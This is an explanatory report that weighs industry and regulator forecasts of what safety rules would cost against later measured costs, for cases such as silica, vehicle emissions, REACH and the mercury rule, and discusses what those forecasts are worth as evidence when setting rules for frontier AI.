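# Industry claims that safety rules cost too much or cannot be met, and what they are worth as evidence for setting AI rules

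## What does it mean to say that a safety rule is too costly or cannot be met?

Before governments adopt safety rules, such as those for factories, cars or drinking water, they usually estimate what a rule will cost and whether firms can comply with it. Firms contribute to these estimates because they know their own plants and products better than officials do. They would also rather avoid the expense, and they often say that the rule would ruin them or that nobody can meet it. Researchers have compared the forecasts for some environmental and workplace rules with what compliance later cost. The same dispute is now arising over the regulation of advanced AI, where there is much less history to draw on.

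California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the most powerful AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. If something like it passes, officials will have to write those standards, and a likely form is a rule that any model above a certain level of capability must have a certain safeguard. Developers, meaning the companies that train such models, would then comment on the draft. They hold most of the data on what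 the safeguard costs in staff, computing time and lost sales, and some may well reply that it is ruinous or impossible. The officials would then have to decide how much weight to give that reply as evidence.

A capability threshold is the level of AI ability at which added duties begin. Ability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers often use a proxy, usually the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how the state is putting the act into practice. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter against misuse, a limit on access, or protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require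 Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a proposed safeguard that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

### Five claims that sound alike

Suppose the shutdown duty became law and a developer called it unworkable. The developer could mean at least five things, and evidence for one may offer very little support for the others.

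The mildest reading is that the compliance cost is high. Compliance cost is what a firm spends directly to meet a rule, including equipment, running costs, staff, and the paperwork of monitoring, testing and reporting. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on economic analysis, treats it as one part of the social cost, which is everything society gives up because of the rule. For a shutdown switch, the compliance cost would probably be mostly engineers' time and drills to check that the switch works. An outsider can audit this claim fairly easily from payroll records, suppliers' quotes and the spending of developers that already have such a switch, provided the firm shares its accounts.

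The developer might instead mean indirect costs, which are losses that never appear as compliance spending, such as a delayed release, a product that nobody builds, or slower research. Economists differ on which losses belong in this category. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), for example, lists disrupted production and diverted management attention under direct costs, while noting that agencies count neither. However these losses are classified, a compliance figure can be accurate and still leave out a real loss.

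An example that follows the logic of the EPA guidance shows how compliance spending can understate a rule's social cost. Suppose an industry sells 1,000 units of a product, a rule adds $10 to the cost of making each one, and the higher price cuts sales to 900. A forecaster who multiplies $10 by the old sales figure predicts a compliance cost of $10,000, which is too high because firms end up spending $9,000. But buyers and sellers also lose what they would have gained from the 100 units no longer sold. If supply and demand are straight lines, that loss is half of $10 × 100, or $500, which brings the social cost to $9,500. The additional loss is small here but can be large. For example, a developer that shelves a model because of a rule may spend nothing on compliance but lose a year of revenue.

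Evidence on indirect costs is usually thin. It would have to come from release dates, cancelled products, and comparisons with firms or periods that the rule did not affect. Harrington and colleagues cite two economy-wide modelling studies from 1990 that put the long-run social cost of regulation 30 to 50 percent above direct spending, but they add that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes and that perhaps nobody can. They also report that agencies' cost analyses count neither discouraged investment nor slowed innovation. A developer's claim that a safeguard will slow innovation is therefore hard to support or refute.

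A rule is economically feasible if the industry can pay for it and survive, even if some firms fail. The relevant evidence includes the cost relative to the industry's revenue and profit, whether firms can raise their prices, and whether competitors elsewhere must follow the rule too. A large cost may be a small share of an industry's income. Even if one company honestly expects to close, that is not enough to show that the others would close too.

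Technical feasibility does not, in principle, depend on money. A safeguard is technically feasible if firms can implement it with methods that exist or that they can expect to have by the deadline. Whether a developer can meet the shutdown duty, for example, depends on how it released the model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines. For those copies, the objection that the duty cannot be met would be true.

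The best evidence on such claims tends to be specific. In 2016 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of silica dust in workplace air, and industry groups sued. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA* (2017), the agency had examined the affected industries job by job, recording current exposure and looking for controls that would bring it under the new limit. It found the limit achievable in 87 of 90 job categories in general industry. For foundries it had more than 1,000 air samples from nearly 100 sites, and a study by the foundries' own trade association showed that most foundry job categories were already below the limit.

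The foundries replied that exposure varies so unpredictably that a firm would have to aim far below the limit to be sure of staying under it. The court rejected this argument that they could not *always* comply. Its legal test was whether the typical firm could comply in most of its operations. It is easy to confuse "not always" with "not at all" in the same way when discussing AI safeguards. A developer could truthfully say that it is impossible to build a misuse filter that stops every dangerous request, while already running one that stops most of them.

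The last claim is that firms can comply, but not by the rule's deadline. OSHA set different deadlines for meeting the same silica exposure limit: June 2017 for construction firms, June 2018 for foundries and June 2021 for hydraulic fracturing companies. In AI, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. One of those companies might have no objection to audits but find too few qualified auditors available in December. Evidence about a deadline consists of hiring times, construction schedules and supplier backlogs. If it holds up, it is a reason to move the date rather than drop the safeguard. Moving the date also has a downside. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues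 call a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

### Forecasts, later costs and the baseline

An ex ante estimate is a forecast of a rule's cost made before the rule takes effect. The ex post cost is also an estimate, made after firms have complied, so it can be wrong too. For many purposes, though, it is the best available figure to check the forecast against.

The cost of a rule is the difference between a world with the rule and a world without it. Harrington and colleagues point out that a forecaster has to model both. A researcher looking back can observe the world with the rule but still has to reconstruct the baseline, which EPA (2024) defines as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the regulation. When EPA restricted lead in petrol in the 1980s, its analysts expected refining costs to rise by about $600 million a year. World oil prices then collapsed, which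 obscured the rule's effect on costs. Harrington and colleagues found no retrospective study of that rule's cost, only indirect signs that the forecast had been about right or somewhat high.

Baselines will be hard to set in AI because developers already do some of what a law might require. Two of the three federal bills would rely on independent organisations to verify safety. Suppose one of these bills passes after the companies in Stan's report have hired their auditors. If the companies would have kept paying those auditors anyway, the fees are part of the baseline, and only the extra work the law requires counts as its cost. If they would have let the contracts lapse once attention moved elsewhere, nearly all the spending counts as a cost of the law. Nobody will be able to observe what the companies would have done without the law, and a developer that wants the law to look expensive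 will assume that the contracts would have lapsed.

### One forecast, three verdicts

Even with an agreed baseline, a forecast can be too high for total cost but not for unit cost, or the reverse. Unit cost is the cost per plant, per model or per unit of harm reduced, and total cost is that figure summed over everything the rule covers. Harrington and colleagues use an invented pollution rule to show how far the two can diverge. The regulator expects the rule to apply to 100 plants, each emitting 100 units of pollution a day. Each plant must cut its emissions to 25 units a day, at a cost of $200,000. The forecast total is therefore $20 million to remove 7,500 units a day, or about $2,667 per unit. The table compares this forecast with three possible outcomes.

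| | Forecast | Compliance is cheaper | There are more plants | Plants are more numerous, cleaner and cheaper to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant, before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Daily emissions per plant, after | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
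| Units removed | 7,500 | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $4,000 |

If compliance is cheaper than expected, the forecast was double the real cost on every measure. Most people picture this case when they hear that costs were overestimated. If the regulator counted too few plants, its forecasts of the cost per plant and per unit of pollution were right, but the industry pays 50% more in total than predicted.

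In the right-hand column, each plant spends half of what the regulator expected, but there are twice as many plants, so the total is $20 million, as forecast. The plants were also cleaner to begin with than anyone thought, so each removes only 25 units of pollution instead of 75, at a cost of $4,000 per unit. The forecast was therefore too high per plant, too low per unit of pollution, and correct in total. An industry lobbyist and an environmental campaigner could each quote a true figure from this column and reach opposite conclusions about the regulator's competence.

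For an AI rule, the closest equivalent of a plant is a model above the threshold, and the number of such models is likely to be a large source of error. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations will cover more models as developers train bigger ones, so the cost per model could fall while the total cost rises. The bottom row of the table has no good equivalent for AI yet. Engineers can measure what leaves a chimney, but there is no agreed unit for the misuse that a filter has prevented, so it is hard to say what a given reduction in risk has cost.

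### Whose estimate is it?

Forecasts that companies and trade associations publish to oppose a rule differ from the estimates that regulators publish to justify one, but writers often mix them. The American Prospect, in an article on overestimated costs, lists an asbestos forecast by a consulting firm that OSHA had hired directly above the chemical industry's benzene forecast of $350,000 per plant. Harrington and colleagues wanted to know whether agencies' own estimates are biased, meaning that their errors do not average out, so they left industry forecasts, which firms may inflate for strategic reasons, out of their comparison. Studies of the two kinds of forecast have found different things, so proof that an industry exaggerates does not establish that its regulator does too.

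Agency estimates are not independent of industry's, though, and can carry some of industry's bias even when the regulator works in good faith. According to Harrington and colleagues, most of the data behind agency estimates comes directly or indirectly from industry. For a rule on pulp and paper mills, EPA asked the main trade association for help because it could collect figures from its members. EPA also gives much of its cost analysis to contractors, who hire industry experts, often former employees of the firms concerned. When car makers commissioned their own study of what California's low-emission standards would cost, officials had to respond to it whether or not they believed it.

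How much of an industry's claim a regulator passes on presumably depends on whether it can ask anyone else. For pesticide rules, EPA's analysts often call county farm advisers to find out how much land a ban would affect and what else farmers could spray. Frontier AI has few such independent sources, because most people who know what a safeguard costs to run work for the companies that would have to run it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside those companies to test models before deployment. Officials would then see the models up close, but not necessarily the companies' accounts.

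## How far did industry's own forecasts exceed the later cost?

Researchers have checked regulators' forecasts more often than industry's. The earliest such study known to Simpson (2011, *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*) checked both. The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett carried it out for EPA in 1980. For five pollution rules from the 1970s, the firm compared the capital spending that EPA and industry had each forecast with what companies spent between 1974 and 1977. Industry's forecast was too high in four of the five cases, and EPA's in three. A sixth case, on new car prices, gave a less clear result.

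Most of these errors were moderate. According to Harrington and colleagues, EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below reported spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. But the spending data were poor. Some came from a Census Bureau survey that sorted companies' pollution spending into broad categories such as air and water, without linking it to particular rules. The survey would have counted a filter even if the company bought it for reasons unrelated to the rule, which would make an inflated forecast look more accurate than it was.

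### Hodges's twelve rules

Campaigners more often cite *Falling Prices* (Hodges, 1997), which compared forecast costs with later costs for twelve environmental and workplace rules. All twelve forecasts were too high, and eleven were more than double the later cost. Hodges and the economist Eban Goodstein also presented the cases in *The American Prospect*.

Most of the forecasts in this study came from outside industry, although Simpson describes it as a study of industry's estimates. Goodstein and Hodges's article covers eleven of the cases, counting the two coke-oven rules separately. They attribute only three of the forecasts to industry: those for benzene controls at chemical plants, for replacing CFCs in car air conditioners, and for permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Six came from regulators or their consultants, including the one for vinyl chloride. Another came from a United Nations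 committee, and Goodstein and Hodges don't say who made the last, on strip mining.

The air-conditioner case shows that even comparisons with industry's own forecasts can be very imprecise. In 1993 carmakers expected the restrictions on CFCs to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car. By 1997 the estimated cost was $40 to $400. The carmakers' forecast was therefore 1.6 to 30 times the later estimate, depending on which ends of the two ranges are compared.

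Harrington and colleagues also object that some of the twelve cases compare one forecast with a later forecast. In 1987, for example, EPA expected that controlling air pollution from coke ovens would cost about $4 billion, and by 1991 it expected $250 million to $400 million. The later figure was still a forecast, so it doesn't show what the steel industry spent.

The other objection is that Goodstein and Hodges do not establish what pollution and costs would have been without the rule, so it is unclear how much of the change in either was due to it. Strip mining raises a related problem. Forecasters expected land restoration to cost $6 to $12 per ton of coal, and eastern mines ended up paying $0.50 to $1. But costs fell partly because buyers switched to coal from places that were cheaper to restore, and the lower figure excludes any losses to the owners of the abandoned deposits.

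In a European study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, Bailey and colleagues (2002) examined cost estimates that industries gave while negotiating with regulators. Simpson reports that they found these estimates consistently higher than the later cost. *Do Environmental Regulations Cost as Much as We Think They Do?* (Monahan, McFatridge and Whittaker-Cumming, 2018) quotes an analysis for the European Commission that reached a similar but weaker conclusion. The analysts knew of only a few cases in which costs had exceeded the forecast, but they offered only anecdotes to support the idea that private companies' costs are overestimated.

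### Cars and fuel

The best numbers come from American rules on cars and fuel, because industry and regulators often forecast the cost of the same rule in the same units. *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) compared forecasts with later price changes for six fuel rules and eleven vehicle standards. Forecasts from every source tended to be too high, and EPA's were the closest.

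*Innovation and Regulation in the Automobile Sector* (Hwang and Peak 2006) reprints figures for four of the fuel rules and adds several cases of its own. Hwang worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted California to adopt stricter car standards. The table below uses the paper's figures, with fuel costs in cents per gallon and car costs in dollars per vehicle. The last column divides industry's forecast by the later figure.

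| Rule | Industry's forecast | Regulator's forecast | Later figure | Industry's forecast as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal limit on summer petrol vapour | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Federal reformulated petrol, phase 1 | 7.4–14.0 | 3.1–5.1 | 2.2 | 3.4–6.4 |
| Federal reformulated petrol, phase 2 | 10.8–19.4 | 4.6–6.8 | 5.1–7.2 | 1.5–3.8 |
| Federal low-sulphur diesel | 3.3 | 1.9–2.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
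| California reformulated petrol | 23 | 12–17 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Federal car standard for 1996 (Tier 1) | $432 | $150 | $88 | 4.9 |
| California low-emission car standard | $1,689 | $199 | $168 | 10.1 |

In every row, industry's forecast was too high and further from the later cost than the regulator's. The multiples are less certain than they look, however. In phase 2 of the federal petrol rule, the price rose by 7.2 cents, which Anderson and Sherwood corrected to 5.1 cents to allow for an unusual price for one additive. Using the corrected figure, Hwang and Peak report that the forecast from the oil industry's main trade association was up to 280% too high. Against the uncorrected figure, it was at most about 170% too high. The correction may well be right, but it is a judgement, and it makes the industry's error look larger.

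The later figure for California's petrol comes from comparing prices before and after the rule. Researchers found that California's price exceeded the average in five other American cities by 5.4 cents more in 1997 than in 1995. Petrol prices were volatile at the time, so some of that increase may have had other causes.

More generally, a price rise can differ from the cost of meeting a rule. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a study for California's air regulator, reports that car prices did not track the cost of the equipment added under the emission standards of 1975 and 1979–1981. In some years the average price within a class of car fell even as the equipment became more expensive. The report cites one study in which carmakers absorbed the whole cost at first and passed on two-thirds of it the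 following year. A researcher who looked only at prices could therefore mistake a costly rule for a cheap one. This matters less for the Tier 1 car standard, because its later figure of $88 came from carmakers' own reports to the Bureau of Labor Statistics of how much the clean-air requirements affected prices.

The largest multiple in the table is for California's low-emission standard, which the state adopted in 1990 and reviewed every two years. At the 1994 review, carmakers put the cost of meeting it at $1,689 per car. Sierra Research, a consulting firm the industry had hired, thought $1,019 was more plausible, or $775 if the standard applied across the country. The state regulator expected $114. In 1998 its staff looked at what carmakers had done and put the actual cost at $83.

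On those raw figures, the carmakers' forecast was too high by a factor of 20. But the carmakers had counted the cost of moving up from an older federal standard, while the regulator had counted only the cost of moving up from the newer, stricter Tier 1 standard. Hwang and Peak add $85 to the regulator's figures to cover the earlier step. That raises the actual cost to $168 and reduces the carmakers' error to a factor of ten. On the same basis, Sierra Research's forecast was too high by a factor of six.

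The tenfold gap depends on accepting the regulator's own figure for what its rule cost. Harrington and colleagues mention a rival study, also from 1998, that reached a very different figure for the actual cost, mainly because it treated indirect costs differently. They add that Sierra Research's forecast had differed from the regulator's for a similar reason. So some of the tenfold gap was probably a disagreement about what counts as a cost, which later data could not have settled. The carmakers' figure still looks inflated, since their own consultant cut it by 40%.

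### European chemicals law

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to supply safety data on them. While the law was under debate, Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, estimated it would cost industry €20 billion to €30 billion in total. The German industry confederation paid the consultants Arthur D. Little for a study that, in its worst case, projected the loss of 2.35 million German jobs. The European Commission, which had proposed the law, forecast direct costs to the chemical industry of €2.3 billion over 11 years.

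The last deadline for registering existing substances passed in 2018. ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019) puts the cost of registration up to then at €3 billion and concludes that the industry was wildly wrong. ChemSec is a campaign group, and its comparison is uneven because it compares a forecast for the whole law with the cost of registration alone. Companies also pay for other parts of REACH, such as applying for permission to keep using the most hazardous substances.

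ChemSec describes registration as the main cost of the law. If it made up at least half of the total, the total was no more than €6 billion, and even the bottom of Cefic's range, €20 billion, was more than three times too high. That figure would have been right only if everything other than registration had cost €17 billion. The Commission's €2.3 billion forecast was too low, but its forecast for the law as a whole, €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion, may have been about right.

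The German study is harder to score because it described a worst case rather than a prediction, but nothing like that worst case seems to have happened. According to the European Commission's 2018 evaluation of REACH, EU chemical sales rose from €458 billion in 2005 to €519 billion in 2015, and there was no sign of major harm across the EU from substances that companies had withdrawn. But the evaluation also cites a survey in which nearly a third of companies said a substance they dealt in had left the market because of registration costs. Asked how REACH had affected their capacity to innovate, 35% reported a negative effect and 11% a positive one. Europe's share of world chemical sales fell from 32% to 15% between 1995 and 2015, and the Commission could not tell whether REACH had contributed. The €3 billion figure excludes indirect costs like these.

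### The American mercury rule

In 2012 EPA limited emissions of mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power plants. This is the best-documented American case of recent years, although researchers have tested EPA's forecast rather than the industry's. EPA expected the rule to cost the power sector $9.6 billion a year by 2015. According to E&E News' *EPA air reg's price tag* (2021), a consultant concluded in 2015 that the actual cost was about $2 billion a year. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Affirmation of Appropriate and Necessary Supplemental Finding* (2022) traces the later estimates to a court declaration by James Staudt of Andover Technology Associates and to a joint letter from the industry's trade associations and unions. E&E News adds that in 2019 trade groups put the cumulative cost at more than $18 billion, which is less than two years of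 spending at the rate EPA forecast.

EPA's *Supplemental Data and Analysis for the National Emission Standards* (2021) compares the pollution controls that the agency had expected at each generating unit with those that companies had installed by the end of 2016. EPA had expected new controls to cost $7.0 billion a year, but $4.4 billion of that was for controls that companies did not install. Controls that they did install accounted for $1.7 billion. EPA had no data on most of the remainder, which was for upgrades to existing equipment.

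Companies also installed controls that EPA had not predicted, which it valued very roughly at $2.2 billion a year. EPA had overestimated the cost of controls by $2.2 billion a year if companies installed these only because of the mercury rule, and by the full $4.4 billion if they did so for other reasons, such as separate limits on smog. EPA had also expected natural gas to cost about twice what it did, and extra spending on gas made up a quarter of the original forecast.

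This method values every device at the price EPA first assumed, so it tests how many devices companies bought, not whether each one cost what EPA expected. That may partly explain why the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, calculates a larger overestimate of $7.2 billion. It points to one mercury control that became much cheaper than expected. The figures also had political uses. The Trump administration relied on the $9.6 billion in 2020 when it removed the rule's legal basis, and EPA published its lower estimate while proposing to restore that basis.

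Evidence on the power companies' own forecasts is patchier. E&E News, citing one company's financial reports, says the company later cut its estimate to $345 million. EDF names FirstEnergy among many companies that lowered theirs, partly because they found cheaper methods and partly because EPA had adjusted the final rule. If a company lowered its forecast after the rule was softened, the original may have been reasonable for the rule as proposed. A prediction that the rule would leave gaps in the electricity supply also proved wrong, but E&E News' *How EPA's power plant rule dodged industry 'fear-spreading'* quotes industry representatives who partly credit the extra time that EPA allowed.

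Financial reports are a useful check on such forecasts, because a company that exaggerates a cost to its investors may hurt its own share price. Monahan and colleagues describe a 2016 study which found that oil companies stressed the economic danger of a federal renewable fuel rule when they wrote to regulators, but told shareholders that the rule was an ordinary cost of doing business.

### Long lists of the same rules

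Several campaign groups have published lists of failed industry forecasts. Public Citizen's *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) makes the strongest claim, that actual costs never reached industry's estimates in thirty years of federal regulation. But industry had not overestimated the cost in one of the five cases in the 1980 study for EPA.

The lists draw heavily on one another. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Industry Opposition to Government Regulation* (2010) reprints figures from Hodges, and a later Pew list relies on Public Citizen and Hodges. ChemSec (2004) has a chapter called "The ABC of overestimation", nearly the same heading that Goodstein and Hodges had used. Anyone who added up the entries in these lists, the *Prospect* article and Monahan and colleagues' report would count the CFC phase-out five times and the American acid rain programme at least four times.

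Repetition also hides how much the numbers for a single rule can vary. For acid rain, industry's overestimate was about 80% in a study that Hwang and Peak cite. It was a factor of 15 if one divides the $1,500 that industry expected a permit to cost by the 1997 price of about $100.

Some of the "actual" costs are themselves forecasts. Pew's table of Hodges's figures has a column for the "actual cost or revised estimate" but doesn't show which figures are which. For cotton dust in textile mills it gives $205 million a year, a revised forecast from 1978, although Goodstein and Hodges report a 1982 study that put the cost at $83 million. Using the higher figure makes the original forecast look more accurate. For catalytic converters, Pew compares the carmakers' $860 with $288, which the National Academy of Sciences forecast in 1972, before the rule took effect. For air bags, Pew compares the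 carmakers' $800 with a real cost of about $300, but its source for the $300 is a 1981 newspaper article, published three years before the mandate.

The choice of cases is harder to fix, because advocates of regulation naturally remember the forecasts that failed badly. Industry also chooses cases that suit its argument. Public Citizen describes how the American Industrial Health Council estimated the cost of a proposed OSHA policy on cancer-causing chemicals in 1977. The council studied seven chemicals out of thousands, picked them to show the greatest burden, and admitted under cross-examination that other choices could have produced different costs. An opponent of regulation could also list rules that cost more than forecast. The list could include truck emission rules, which raised truck prices by more than $21,000 according to a dealers' study reported by Heavy Duty Trucking, where EPA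 had forecast $5,000.

No one can check the forecasts for rules that never took effect. Simpson makes this point about forecasts in general, and it seems especially important for industry's. If officials sometimes drop a rule because industry is right that it would be ruinous, the record loses accurate warnings but keeps exaggerated ones. Companies may also be selective about when they forecast costs at all. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), from the US Congress's audit office, notes that carmakers prefer to argue about technology because they do not want to seem to oppose safety or clean air over money. When they do give a cost, it is usually higher than the regulating agency's.

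### How much overstatement is left

The evidence covers at most about thirty rules, plus the European negotiations that Bailey and colleagues studied, once regulators' forecasts, comparisons between forecasts, and repeats are excluded. Most of the thirty are American rules on cars and fuel. Regulators' own staff made many of the later measurements, and the rules are not a random sample.

Within that group, industry's forecasts were too high far more often than not. The pattern holds in Europe too, and in studies by consultants and academics as well as by campaigners. If industry's forecasts were right on average, it would take a lot of selective reporting to produce this result. But because some rules are missing from the group, it is impossible to say what share of all industry forecasts is inflated.

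The size of the overstatement is much less certain. For cars and fuel, a reasonable summary is that industry forecast two to five times the later cost. The diesel forecast was only 50% too high, while the factor of ten for California's cars depends partly on a disputed choice of what to count. In the 1980 study, EPA's worst forecast was about 2.6 times the reported spending, and industry's errors were only somewhat larger than EPA's. Outside cars and fuel, there are too few clean comparisons to give a typical figure. Nearly all of these numbers are for compliance costs, so they are little help in judging an industry's claim that a rule will delay its products or slow its research.

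## Are regulators' estimates too high as well, and do the numbers prove bias?

Regulators have less reason than industry to exaggerate what a rule will cost, because a high figure makes the rule harder to defend. Some critics suspect them of underestimating costs, since an agency that wants to regulate might prefer its rules to look cheap. If agencies' forecasts were still too high on average, officials could reasonably lower each new estimate before deciding on a rule.

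To check whether regulators also overestimate costs, Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts to suggest rules to study. Each rule needed a cost forecast from an agency experienced in forecasting costs and a fairly detailed later estimate, which usually came from an academic or an independent analyst. The researchers found no detailed later estimate for several of the suggested rules. The 1999 version of the study covers 25 rules: ten from EPA, eight from OSHA, four from California and three from other countries.

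A forecast counted as accurate if the later cost fell within the forecast's own error range or within 25% of it. The underlying studies measured costs too differently for anyone to average the errors, so Harrington and colleagues only sorted the forecasts into groups. They did this for total cost, unit cost, and the reduction in pollution or risk that the agency expected.

| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
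|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Reduction achieved | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's abstract gives six as the number of rules whose total cost was underestimated, but six is the number whose unit cost was underestimated. In the 2000 journal version, which covers 28 rules, Harrington and colleagues found that regulators overestimated total cost for 14 and underestimated it for 3. Simpson reports slightly different numbers for the same version (15 too high, 3 too low and 11 accurate), which add up to 29 rules instead of 28.

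The 1999 table doesn't show a bias in the unit-cost forecasts of EPA and OSHA, which together were too high six times and too low six times. The full table has twelve forecasts that were too high and six that were too low, but half of the twelve came from California, Singapore and Norway.

The type of rule matters even more. Eight of the 25 rules worked through prices or tradable permits, and the agencies overestimated unit cost for seven of them. Among the other 17 rules, five forecasts were too high, six were accurate and six were too low. Price-based rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation but a third of this sample. Harrington and colleagues suggest this is because later data on such rules are easier to get and economists like to study them, and worry that they may have picked rules that were especially prone to overestimates.

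Two of the seven also show how loose the scoring had to be. Singapore and the Norwegian city of Bergen charged drivers to enter the centre, and the authorities set the charge themselves, so they could hardly misjudge the price. Their forecasts counted as too high because traffic fell more than forecast. In Bergen, it fell by 6–7% in the first year instead of the expected 3%.

### Paying less and getting less

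EPA and OSHA overestimated total cost for ten rules and underestimated it for two. Their unit cost estimates showed no such tendency, so much of the error must have come from misjudging how much pollution or risk the rules would remove. OSHA overestimated the reduction for five of its eight rules and underestimated it for none.

Sometimes the agency had misjudged the baseline. OSHA's forecast for its 1972 asbestos rule was too high because workers had been exposed to less asbestos than it assumed. Coke-oven operators also spent far less than OSHA expected in the 1970s, but mainly because many of them did not fully comply with the rule. The controls cost more per unit of reduction than forecast, so full compliance might well have cost more than OSHA said. Lobbyists for stricter rules therefore can't use the low total to prove that OSHA exaggerated.

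In 1986 EPA expected its ban on the pesticide dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then gave many of them an emergency exemption to use a cheaper pesticide, paraquat, and they saved about $400,000 a year. Harrington and colleagues therefore scored EPA's estimate of the total cost as too high, although they note that the extra paraquat also harmed the environment.

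Five years later, two of the three researchers, Harrington and Morgenstern, returned to these results in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (2004). They name incomplete implementation as the main reason agencies had overestimated both costs and benefits. They also find no bias in EPA's cost estimates but describe OSHA's as usually much too high. That is true of OSHA's totals, which were too high for six of eight rules, but its unit costs were too high for three and too low for two. OSHA has to assume in its analyses that every firm will comply, which raises both the forecast cost and the forecast benefit.

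Many of the OSHA cases come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report for the US Congress on what happened after eight OSHA rules took effect. The office reused published case studies for three of the rules and commissioned new research on the other five. It chose most of them because they were well known or controversial, but picked two safety rules more or less at random. To save money, it often looked at only one of the affected industries.

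The largest gap in dollars per year was for cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. OSHA forecast that its 1978 limit would cost textile manufacturers $280.3 million a year, but they spent about $82.8 million a year (both in 1982 dollars). The mills did use most of the controls OSHA had expected. But they were also replacing or rebuilding old machinery to keep up with foreign competition, and the modern equipment ran faster and gave off less dust. Even the lower figure therefore depends on a judgement about what the mills would have spent without the rule.

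OSHA forecast that its formaldehyde rule would cost metal foundries $11.4 million a year, but they spent about $6.0 million. The agency had assumed that foundries would install ventilation and enclose the sources of fumes. Most instead switched to low-formaldehyde resins, which were already on sale when OSHA wrote the rule. Where companies did improve their ventilation, it cost substantially more than OSHA had predicted. The agency overestimated the total even though it underestimated the cost of the method it expected foundries to use.

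Hospitals, however, spent slightly more than forecast on controlling ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas. The office could not collect enough data to check the forecast for grain elevators.

### Larger and more recent reviews

The largest count comes from the White House budget office (2005), which compiled 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996 and applied the same 25% standard. Agencies had overestimated the costs of 16 rules, underestimated those of 12, and been accurate for another 12. Nobody had estimated the later costs of the remaining seven. For EPA's 18 rules, six estimates were too high, six were too low, and six were accurate.

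This is much closer to balance than the earlier totals, partly because the budget office scored some of the same rules differently. It recorded the cost estimates for OSHA's coke-oven and lead rules as underestimates because firms had not installed all the engineering controls the rules required. It also explicitly rejected the earlier verdict on the dinoseb ban for peanut farms, again recording an underestimate, because nobody had measured how much of the crop farmers lost by switching to paraquat. In effect, the budget office asked what a rule would have cost if firms had followed it, which is the better question for most purposes.

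The result also depends on which rules are included. Thirteen of the 47 entries are restrictions on pesticides, and the list counts some of these once per crop. The ban on a soil pesticide called DBCP appears three times, with a cost estimate that was too low for beans, okra and peas, accurate for cotton, and 20 times too high for grapes. Without the pesticide entries, 11 estimates were too high, 6 too low and 10 accurate, so overestimates again outnumber underestimates.

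The same review found that agencies overestimated benefits more often than costs. Of the 39 rules with a later estimate of benefits, 19 had delivered less than forecast and two had delivered more. A campaigner who quotes the overestimated costs should therefore check whether the benefits were also lower than forecast.

There is less evidence from Europe. Simpson describes a British study by MacLeod and colleagues (2006), who used the 25% standard. They found that officials had overestimated the costs of five of eight rules, underestimated two and been about right on one. Oosterhuis and colleagues (2006) compared forecasts with later costs for five European Union environmental rules. Four of the forecasts were at least double the later cost, and the fifth was about right.

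The Dutch forecasts were much more accurate. In 1989 a consultant forecast the costs of the Netherlands' first national environmental plan under eight headings, such as waste management and acid rain. The total was slightly more than €12 billion, 13% above the later estimate. By the 25% standard, five of the eight forecasts were accurate, two were too high and one was too low. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to good Dutch statistics. The broad headings probably helped too, because each covers many measures whose errors can cancel out.

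The most careful recent review is *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), an EPA working paper. It covers only peer-reviewed work and found 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms had complied in substantially different ways from those EPA expected. This casts serious doubt on the agency's ability to predict what firms will do, but it does not show whether costs were higher or lower than EPA had estimated. Only a few of the 28 studies contain evidence on total cost, and eleven are about a single programme, the trading of sulphur dioxide permits by power plants.

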